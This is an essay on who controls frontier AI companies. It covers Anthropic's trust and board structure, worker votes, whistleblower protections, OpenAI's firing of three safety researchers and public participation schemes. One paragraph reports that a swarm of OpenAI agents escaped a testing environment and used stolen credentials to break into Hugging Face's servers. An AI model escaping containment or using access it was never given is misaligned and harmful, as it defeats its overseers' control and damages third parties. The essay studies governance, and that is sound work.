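At that point Anthropic's directors will also start serving three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. On a board of seven, no more than three seats would normally come up at once, so a buyer who won every vote would still need at least two elections to replace a majority. American companies once commonly used staggered terms to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large ones have since moved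 to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has long worried about authoritarian governments or criminals obtaining its technology, and staggered terms give its directors time to resist a hostile buyer.

Class N stock keeps some of Anthropic's most important business partners out of these votes. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4% after the share sale, and a later dilution slightly reduced both stakes. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought Class N stock in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public sale. If a partner sells its stock to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but this only divides the same 49.9% of the vote among more owners.

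A supplier without votes can still influence a company through its contracts. Zinner describes agreements that set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But the contracts affect what a guardian's directors can decide. Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing. It also expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover those payments even if sales of a new model came late. Its total commitments of about $900 billion, spread over many years, would make a long delay much harder to afford.

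### Four of the seven directors

The LTBT elects the other four directors through its Class T share, which carries no vote on general matters. The founders' 50.1% lets them defeat every shareholder proposal, but it doesn't affect the LTBT's 4–3 majority on the board, so it makes no sense to add the two powers together.

The trust reached this position gradually. Morley and colleagues described a five-member board on which the trustees would choose one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised certain amounts of money. A charter adopted in February 2026 gave the trust the right to choose four of seven directors. According to Zinner's summary of the prospectus, one of those four choices needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust could fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

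An empty seat can leave an independent body without the majority it is entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists three directors chosen by the company's trust as of early October: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell's inclusion is an inference, because the announcement of his appointment didn't say who had elected him. Shareholders had elected the other three directors. A fourth trust-appointed director, the software executive Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. For more than four months, the trust had a right to a majority of the board but did not use it. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie between directors.

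The trust's choices matter for safety because Liddell and Narasimhan made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing. According to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They give advice and choose directors. A trustee who thinks a model is unsafe can't order Anthropic to withhold it. She would have to persuade the directors or, if they refused, persuade her fellow trustees to replace some of them.

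To do that in time, she would need to know about the model. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but that the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If the trustees were concerned about what a particular customer was doing with Claude, the first exception could cover the facts they needed. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some major decisions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares.

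### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees have appointed their successors since. Morley and colleagues compare this arrangement to the board of a hospital or another nonprofit that runs a business. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues have to reconsider them every year, but they can serve any number of terms.

The company still has a part in choosing trustees. In the original design, trustees had to consult the directors and the chief executive before making an appointment. The final prospectus, as Zinner reports it, requires advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee and leaves the decision to a majority of the trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders, sits on that committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that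 a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board, and this exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

The trust had four members and one vacant seat when Anthropic filed to go public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

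Anthropic's filing says that the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not one for AI safety. That might suit it to choosing directors, since Bernanke has more experience of running a powerful institution under pressure than most AI researchers do. The trustees would be less well equipped to judge for themselves whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a dangerous model. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Deciding whether that plan serves humanity would test the trustees' technical judgement more than almost any other decision.

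The trust's public record consists mostly of appointments. These show that the trustees have used their main power, though slowly in the case of Kreps's seat. Outsiders can't tell from the appointments whether directors chosen by the trust have disagreed with the founders, or whether the trustees have ever threatened to remove someone. Trustees who privately persuaded managers to change a plan would leave the same public record as trustees who never objected.

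Some of the rules were also secret shortly before the listing. As of 7 October 2026, loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the agreement that created the trust nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party. The voting agreement could conceivably oblige the trust to appoint certain directors, which would leave the trustees less freedom than the charter alone suggests. loops thought Anthropic might release both documents as part of going public, but argued that a company with a mission to benefit humanity should have done so earlier.

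### Changing or overruling the trust

An independent body's security depends on the rules for removing it. In the original design, the trustees could change the trust's powers by agreement with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also act without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects investors from the trustees. The required majority was to rise as the company gained experience and its technology grew more powerful.

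Before the listing, Longterm Wiki, an online reference, reported that this threshold had reached 85% of voting power under an older charter, with an alternative involving 75% of the voting common stock in the founders' hands. Anthropic has since rewritten those rules, so these figures may not be current. According to loops, by September 2026 the charter itself had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained a way for shareholders to dissolve the trust.

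The new share classes would also have changed the effect of the old 85% threshold. If 85% of today's general vote were enough, the founders would supply 50.1 points and need 34.9 more, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Investors could never get past 49.9% without the founders. The rule was written to let investors escape a bad guardian, but they could have used it only with the founders' agreement.

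Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees would take part through Class E, which goes to staff other than the co-founders and has no financial value. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Popular AI, writing after the filing, describes it as a vote on specified protections. Class E gives employees no board seats and no vote on ordinary shareholder proposals. It matters when the founders' 50.1% isn't enough by itself, which Mowshowitz believes is the case for overruling the trust.

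Employees have some advantages over investors as the second key. Many joined because of the company's mission, and they know more about its models than a pension fund does. If the founders tried to remove trustees who were insisting on better safety tests, the staff who run those tests could refuse to help. But the founders can affect employees' careers, and many employees own stock that would lose value if the trustees forced a long delay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff sided with him against the directors who were supposed to protect the mission.

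There is a case for letting somebody overrule the trust. Its trustees choose each other, own none of the company and answer to no voters. If they began to use Anthropic for a private political cause, or stopped paying attention, a trust that nobody could change would itself be a danger. Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and an experiment needs a way to end. But people could use the same power to end the trust because it is working. A high threshold reduces that risk, though it is easier to meet than its size suggests when seven people hold more than half of the general vote and employ most of the other people whose agreement they need.

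Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the trust's share, the company's directors would still have to follow the rules about its public benefit purpose. But like most other PBCs, Anthropic would have no guardian to choose directors who take that purpose seriously.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a corporate law scholar at Harvard, objects to mission guardians and compares them with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns. The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Under the terms of the sale, the board would look after the brand's social mission and choose most of its own future members, while Unilever would control finance and operations and appoint the chief executive.

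The two sides came into open conflict two decades later. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The following year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which could keep selling in the territories. The independent board sued, but a federal judge in New York declined to block the deal while the case proceeded, and the parties settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza. The next year it accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive for supporting the brand's activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the brand had lost its independence.

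Unilever could sell a business while the independent board was still disputing its right to do so. The board had a contract, but Unilever had the money, the factories and the power to appoint the person in charge. A board in that position can protest and go to court, but the decision may be impossible to reverse by the time a judge rules. If an AI developer released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, that decision might also be impossible to reverse.

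Defenders of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's LTBT can reply that Ben & Jerry's independent board had the wrong powers, because it could not choose the directors of its parent company, Unilever. If it had been able to elect most of them, it would not have needed to sue. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, and the LTBT elects most of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's managers answer to that board, which has no parent company above it.

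This reply is right about the formal powers, which matter a lot in an ordinary disagreement. It is less convincing when the guardian's opponents can change those powers. Unilever mostly worked around its independent board, whereas Anthropic's founders, if Mowshowitz is right, could openly overrule the trust with the employees' support. The comparison also shows that a guardian can lose influence without losing any rights, because it depends on others for information, money and staff. Anthropic's trustees get their information from the company, and OpenAI's Foundation gets most of its wealth from the business it supervises.

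The history of Ben & Jerry's is a warning, but the arrangement also had benefits. For about twenty years it allowed an unusually political brand to survive inside a conventional multinational. When the independent board fell out with Unilever, it used its right to sue, so the public learned what the dispute was about. An executive who privately disagreed with Unilever would probably have resigned. Shareholders in most companies have no comparable way to find out that the company has put its budget ahead of its mission.

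### Whose idea of humanity's benefit?

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's also had to decide what its mission required, and reasonable people disagreed about whether leaving the occupied territories was part of it. Anthropic's purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is much vaguer. One trustee might think it requires the company to sell medical AI as quickly as possible, because people are dying of diseases the AI could help cure. Another might want to slow down until researchers understand the models better. Both would be faithful to the purpose, and removing their financial interests would not reduce their disagreement.

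Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity. She thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. Experts in the same report said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The public benefit corporations that went public before it, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are far smaller and don't claim that their products could decide humanity's future.

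An independent guardian can correct for the financial interests of the people in charge, but not for beliefs that trustees share with the company, especially if the trustees consult its leaders before choosing new colleagues and rely on it for information. Bernanke and Fontaine bring experience from outside the AI industry, but residents of Memphis and hospital patients overseas had no part in selecting them. People who accept the case for guardians could still want some of those who choose directors to come from the groups affected by the company's decisions.

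## The case for giving workers votes

Of the groups an AI company affects, its employees would be the easiest to enrol as voters, because they are already on its payroll. Supporters of worker representation want employees to elect some of the people who run a company. A few would also let workers' representatives block the company's most important decisions.

### What workers put in and what they know

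The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), calls employees "labour investors". Shareholders invest money in a company, and employees invest years of work, often learning skills that are worth less elsewhere. Employees are also less able to spread their risk, since an engineer usually has one job while a pension fund can invest in hundreds of companies. Ferreras compares a company governed by shareholders alone to a Britain with a House of Lords for property owners and no House of Commons.

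Defenders of shareholder control would answer that employees receive agreed wages, while shareholders get only what is left over. This difference is smaller at AI companies than at most others, because their staff take much of their pay in stock. But AI researchers also have less to lose than Ferreras's argument suggests. A researcher who is already rich from her shares and could quickly get a job at any of several competitors depends less on her employer than a steelworker in a town with one mill.

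Ferreras's argument about knowledge fits AI better. Regulators could write rules for car safety because a car is a finished object with a known use. But by the time officials understand one version of an AI system, its developer may be selling another. Ferreras expects outside rules either to stifle useful work or to arrive late and suit the companies. She wants the people who build the systems to have a say "each and every time decisions are made".

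Events at OpenAI give her some support. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Months earlier, according to a letter by twenty Democratic members of Congress that cited The New York Times, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would put the release schedule at risk (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

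The two employees knew about the problem early but had no power to make anyone act on it. One case can't show how reliable such warnings usually are, because warnings about things that never happen rarely reach Congress.

Employees also do well on Hayden and Bodie's test for extending votes, which calls for a strong interest in the company and a workable way to identify who has it. Being on the payroll is a good sign that someone cares how the company is run, and payrolls are easy to check. But it is a better sign of an interest in pay and job security than of an interest in whether a model is safe, and relying on payrolls leaves out people who work for the company through a contractor.

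### Ferreras's two chambers

Ferreras proposes giving workers their own representative body, alongside the one investors elect. The two chambers would jointly choose the top managers, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She calls this economic bicameralism, after parliaments with two houses. Worker cooperatives go further, since their workers own the whole business, but Ferreras presents the second chamber as a change existing corporations could make without a complete overhaul.

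Suppose each chamber has ten members and the company wants to release a model early. Nine of the investors' representatives vote in favour, but only four of the workers' do. The plan fails despite having 13 of the 20 votes, because it lacks a majority in the workers' chamber. A proposal to double the budget for safety testing would also fail with 13 votes if all ten of the workers' representatives supported it but only three of the investors' did.

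The veto is therefore better for stopping things than for starting them. How much it would protect the public depends on which decisions need both chambers' consent. A deadlock would delay a model's release if every release needs approval, but not if managers can release models without asking. Ferreras's "main strategic decisions" would presumably include releasing a powerful new model, but somebody would have to list the decisions that count, and managers would have reason to keep the list short.

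Codetermination gives workers less power than this. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. But the chair can cast a second vote to break a tie, and Ferreras points out that investors choose the chair.

| Arrangement | Workers' representation | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, companies with at least 150 employees | A minority of seats on the board or another management body | Owners' side can prevail |
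| Germany, most companies with 500 to 2,000 employees | One-third of the supervisory board | Shareholders' side prevails |
| Germany, most companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half of the supervisory board | Shareholders' side prevails through the chair |
| Ferreras's two chambers | The whole of one chamber | The proposal fails |

An American company could give its workers some voting power by issuing them a class of voting stock. Anthropic's Class E stock, for example, gives employees votes on a limited set of matters. A workers' chamber that the company set up might violate the National Labor Relations Act, a 1935 law that forbids employers to dominate or finance an organisation that deals with them over pay and conditions. Congress wrote that rule to stop companies from creating unions they controlled, and a chamber would carry the same risk if its members' careers depended on the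 managers they were supposed to check.

### What happened when workers joined boards

The usual economic objection to worker representation is called hold-up. Once owners have built a factory, they can't easily take their money back, so workers with a share of control can demand more of the profits. Owners who foresee this will build less. This would be a serious concern for AI companies, which commit enormous sums to data centres years before they know how much the computing will earn.

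The effect of worker directors is hard to measure by comparing companies that have them with companies that don't, because the companies differ in many other ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) avoids this problem by studying a change in German law. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board. The reform exempted new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for most existing ones. Two similar companies could therefore face different rules for years because one had incorporated a few months earlier. To account for anything else that changed around 1994, the paper also compares the older and newer stock corporations with limited liability companies of the same age, which the reform did not affect.

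The result was the opposite of what the hold-up theory predicts. Companies with worker directors had more capital, in total and per employee. They outsourced less of their production and had somewhat more skilled workers. Jäger and colleagues found no increase in these companies' wages relative to others, and no clear effect on profitability.

Finland introduced worker representation in 1991 for companies with at least 150 employees. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, compared those companies with smaller ones that the law did not cover. The rate at which workers quit did not change, though it should have fallen if having a voice made jobs better. Job security, health, wages and workers' own ratings of their jobs improved slightly at most. Productivity and the companies' chances of survival rose a little. In interviews and surveys, participants described representation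 mainly as a way to share information, and it did not seem to give workers much more power.

These are the best causal studies of board-level representation, and they make it hard to argue that a few worker directors would scare off investment. They give less support to the idea that worker votes would change what a company does. *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for democratising AI companies from the research organisation the Collective Intelligence Project, credits German codetermination with "shared prosperity and inclusive growth". The Finnish results are more modest. If board seats barely improved the jobs of the workers who held the votes, they probably wouldn't do much for people outside the company.

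Neither study's findings necessarily apply to AI companies. In both countries owners could still outvote the workers, so the studies don't show how investors would react to Ferreras's veto. German and Finnish unions also negotiate wages for whole industries, which may be why worker directors had so little effect on pay. American AI companies have no such bargaining. Neither study measured whether worker directors made dangerous products safer. An AI developer's board might benefit more than most from hearing what its staff know, but this is a guess, since the studies covered other kinds of companies.

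### Petitions, unions and whistleblower law

AI workers in the United States mostly have to influence their employers without votes. Their best-known recent effort is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 by the start of August. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI.

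The petition shows that many insiders are worried, but it is weak evidence that workers would restrain their managers, since many of those managers signed it too. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the petition as companies. The signatories asked governments for help rather than asking their own employers to slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company thinks it can risk slowing down alone. Worker directors at one company would face the same pressure from competitors.

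Some staff have turned to unions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at the London offices of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's links with the Israeli military and to its decision that February to drop a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. British law can require an employer to negotiate with a union that has enough support, but only over pay, hours and holidays, so a union recognised this way would have no right to bargain over military contracts, the main reason for the campaign. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in the United States in 2021, admits contractors as well as employees. Google does not bargain with it, so the union relies on publicity, legal complaints and protest.

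An employee who can't change a decision from inside may want to report it. In 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about risks. According to The Hill, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They also asked companies to stop making staff sign agreements not to criticise their employer.

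California responded to part of this with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

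The law protects employees only when they report to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate. A safety tester who tells a journalist or a nonprofit about the same danger can't rely on this protection. A salesperson who comes across the evidence by accident can't rely on it either, because assessing such risks is not her job. Both might have claims under other laws, but they would find out whether those claims hold only after losing their jobs.

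### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff in the autumn of 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

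OpenAI said it dismissed the three employees for repeatedly violating its policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026), but it has not disclosed what they were. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and strongly agreed with the safety recommendations the three had made on leaving. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another organisation involved in the investigation.

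In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting work, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

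Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. An employer can reasonably worry about disappearing messages when staff discuss confidential work, but plenty of people use them for privacy. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. If so, they could have broken a rule in good faith, and OpenAI could have punished a real violation and still frightened other staff out of talking to evaluators. The members of Congress who wrote to Altman in late October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

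SB 53 would probably not have protected the researchers' conversations with METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. American employers can also generally dismiss people without giving a reason. If a German workplace has a works council, a body elected by its employees, the employer must explain a planned dismissal to the council or the dismissal is void. The council can't usually stop a dismissal, but it would have heard the allegations against Korbak before he lost his job. For safety staff who work with outside evaluators, that might be worth more than a minority of board seats.

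### Workers without shares

Most arguments for worker representation in AI are about people like Korbak. The industry also depends on data workers, who label images, rate chatbots' answers and write examples for models to learn from. Many work for contractors, often in poorer countries, and own no stock in the company whose models they improve.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, investigated one such arrangement for Time magazine. OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label text to train a filter to recognise harmful content. Workers in Nairobi read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and some told Perrigo it had left them with lasting distress. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover managers and other costs.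 OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on AI systems and social media platforms met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union.

Data workers in rich countries earn more but have some of the same problems. The contractor GlobalLogic employed people in the United States to rate the answers of Google's AI products. It paid specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while raters who came through other suppliers got $18 to $22 for the same work, according to *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (Bansal, Wired, 2025). Some raters had begun organising with the Alphabet Workers Union over pay and job security. More than 200 lost their jobs in 2025, and two filed complaints with the federal labour board alleging retaliation. Internal documents suggested that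 the raters had also been training a system that could replace them. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

Giving votes only to "employees" would exclude nearly all of these data workers, and including them would change who wins. Imagine a company with 4,000 employees and 12,000 data workers at its contractors. If all 16,000 elect the workers' chamber, the data workers hold three-quarters of the votes and could insist on a minimum wage at contractors. If only direct employees vote, they would decide how much to spend on labelling, even though their stock gains value when it gets cheaper. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends including as wide a range of workers as possible, from elite engineers to support staff. But a contractor may serve several AI companies in the same month, and its workers may not know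 which one they are working for, so an AI company could struggle to list its voters.

### Can workers stand in for the public?

Workers' votes can protect people outside the company only if workers want roughly what those people want. They partly do when the risks are catastrophic. An engineer at OpenAI and her children would suffer from a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid like anybody else, and she would rather not be known for having caused it. The case is strongest where the public's main problem is not knowing what is happening, because workers can inform the public without much harm to themselves if the law protects them.

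Employees' stock complicates this argument. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of her company's shares, and a six-month delay for safety tests would reduce their value by 10%, or $400,000. If the company skipped the delay and the model turned out to be dangerous, she would face about the same danger as a nurse in Manila, but the nurse would get none of the $400,000. These sums are plausible. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in a single transaction in October 2025.

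Equity can also keep people quiet. Vox reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. Kokotajlo's choice shows that some employees will put the public first at great financial cost, but people designing a system of representation can't assume that most would.

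Some ways of giving employees votes would make the problem worse. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks listed its shares in 2021, it created a class of employee stock with ten votes per share. The Collective Intelligence Project offers this as a model for AI companies, but warns that employees can't necessarily be relied on to serve the public when a small elite among them stands to become rich. Votes at Ginkgo depend on how many shares an employee holds, so a scientist with 100,000 has a million votes and a technician with 1,000 has 10,000. The people with the most to gain from a higher share price therefore have the most say. Giving each person one vote would avoid this, as would barring workers' representatives from owning stock while they serve.

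Neither change would correct for who chooses to work at an AI company. Someone who thinks nobody should be building these systems is unlikely to apply for a job there, and someone who comes to think so later will probably leave. Those who remain may worry a great deal about safety, as the July petition shows, but most presumably believe their own company should carry on. Data workers have no shares to protect, but they could lose their income within days of a pause. Neither group has special knowledge of what it is like to live beside a data centre or to lose a job to the models it helped to build.

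## The case for giving the public a part in decisions

Employees share some of the public's interests, but nobody outside the industry chose them, or the founders, investors or trustees, to represent the public. Supporters of public participation think a company that claims to act for humanity should let ordinary people help make its decisions.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, and John Tasioulas, a philosopher, wrote *We need to democratize AI* just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him back. They argue that the four directors who dismissed him lacked legitimacy, a recognised authority to give binding orders, and that this helps explain why the decision collapsed so quickly. The directors gave only a vague explanation, and nothing in OpenAI's structure obliged them to justify themselves to employees or the public. Landemore and Tasioulas take no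 view on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed.

Landemore and Tasioulas want AI companies to answer to a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery who hear evidence and discuss it before reaching a view. In Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*, Landemore and Rich Wilson explain that the assembly would draw its members from all over the world and could replace or join a company's appointed directors.

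Americans seem reluctant to let AI companies decide for them. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. The support for experts fits a trust made up of distinguished specialists better than a group of people chosen by lottery.

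More legitimacy might not have saved OpenAI's board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and a citizens' assembly could not have forced them to stay.

### Public directors and affected groups

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants members of the public on the boards of AI companies. According to The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies*, he wants "an inclusive set of people" who can see what is going on and act differently from regulators. A director can attend the meeting where managers propose a release date, ask for the test results and vote, while a regulator mostly sees what the company has to disclose.

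The Corporate Governance Institute expects other directors to find public members a nuisance at first. A public director would need stockholders' votes, unless the company's charter let someone else choose her. Once on the board, she would owe the company the same legal duties as her colleagues, so she usually couldn't share confidential test results with the people she was there to represent. On a board of seven, she could also lose every vote 6–1. A mission guardian such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could at least get her elected, for example by asking a citizens' panel to suggest one of the four directors it chooses.

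In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, the political philosopher Aytac proposes a more powerful body, the Citizen Board of Governance. These boards, made up of randomly selected people, would sit inside the largest social media and search companies and have authority to make binding decisions about the algorithms that rank what users see. Aytac argues that these algorithms settle political questions, such as how much visibility a minority opinion deserves, and that giving a government control of the algorithms would only concentrate the same power somewhere else. Each board would deal with a single issue, because a group of non-specialists can't master everything a company does. He limits the proposal to social media and search, but a chatbot that answers political questions for hundreds of millions of people raises a similar problem.

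A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, though AI companies affect some people far more than others. Memphis, where xAI installed its gas turbines, has about 0.2% of the US population. If organisers picked 150 Americans at random, there would be roughly a three in four chance that none came from Memphis.

The legal scholars Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, focus on the groups that a system affects most. They point out that many harms are collective. Aerial surveillance of Baltimore's majority-Black neighbourhoods affected whole communities, and someone who gives her DNA to a company also exposes her relatives. Some laws already provide for such groups to participate. European data protection law includes consulting affected people when an organisation assesses the risks of using their data, and Colorado required a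 task force on facial recognition to include members of affected groups.

Kaminski and Malgieri trace these laws to an odd alliance between community activists and risk managers. The activists often want the power to refuse a harmful system, while the risk managers want information that will help them run it with fewer problems. The resulting laws tend to be vague about whom a company must consult and what it must do with the answers. Kaminski and Malgieri consider participation necessary but not sufficient for accountability. They would also give affected groups a right to challenge a system already in use, with some chance of changing its design or stopping it.

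### Arnstein's ladder of participation

Organisations use the word "participation" for anything from a leaflet to a binding vote. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US government programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, ranked these practices on an eight-rung ladder by how much power citizens gained. The examples in the right-hand column apply her ranking to an AI company.

| Rung | Arnstein's category | What it could mean at an AI company |
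|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Members of the public run the company or one of its programmes |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A citizens' panel has the final say on certain decisions |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | The company and a panel must agree before a decision takes effect |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | The company picks a few outsiders to advise it and can overrule them |
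| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The company runs surveys or forums without promising to follow them |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | The company publishes its rules but invites no reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | The company treats objections as anxieties that education will cure |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | The company sets up a panel to win support for its plans |

*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a "right to AI", reports that AI developers usually get no higher than informing or consultation in Arnstein's ranking of public participation. The ranking measures power, not quality, so a careful consultation might produce a better decision than a badly prepared panel with a veto. But a company can hold a consultation mainly for appearances. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for ‘More Inclusive’ AI*, calls this "ethics-washing"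 and warns that participants may feel they wasted their time if their contributions never reach the final product.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, written principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic's employees compiled the early version. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to help write another, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

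A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match by race because its tools did not track it. The organisers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because trials without that filter had produced confused and off-topic suggestions.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The organisers supplied the first 21, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered duplicate, hateful, meaningless or impractical, which left 275. One of the removed statements would have had the AI report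 illegal activity. The organisers thought a new principle alone could not enable a model to do this.

To choose among the rest, the organisers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, A and B. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability that a member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | A) × P(agree | B).

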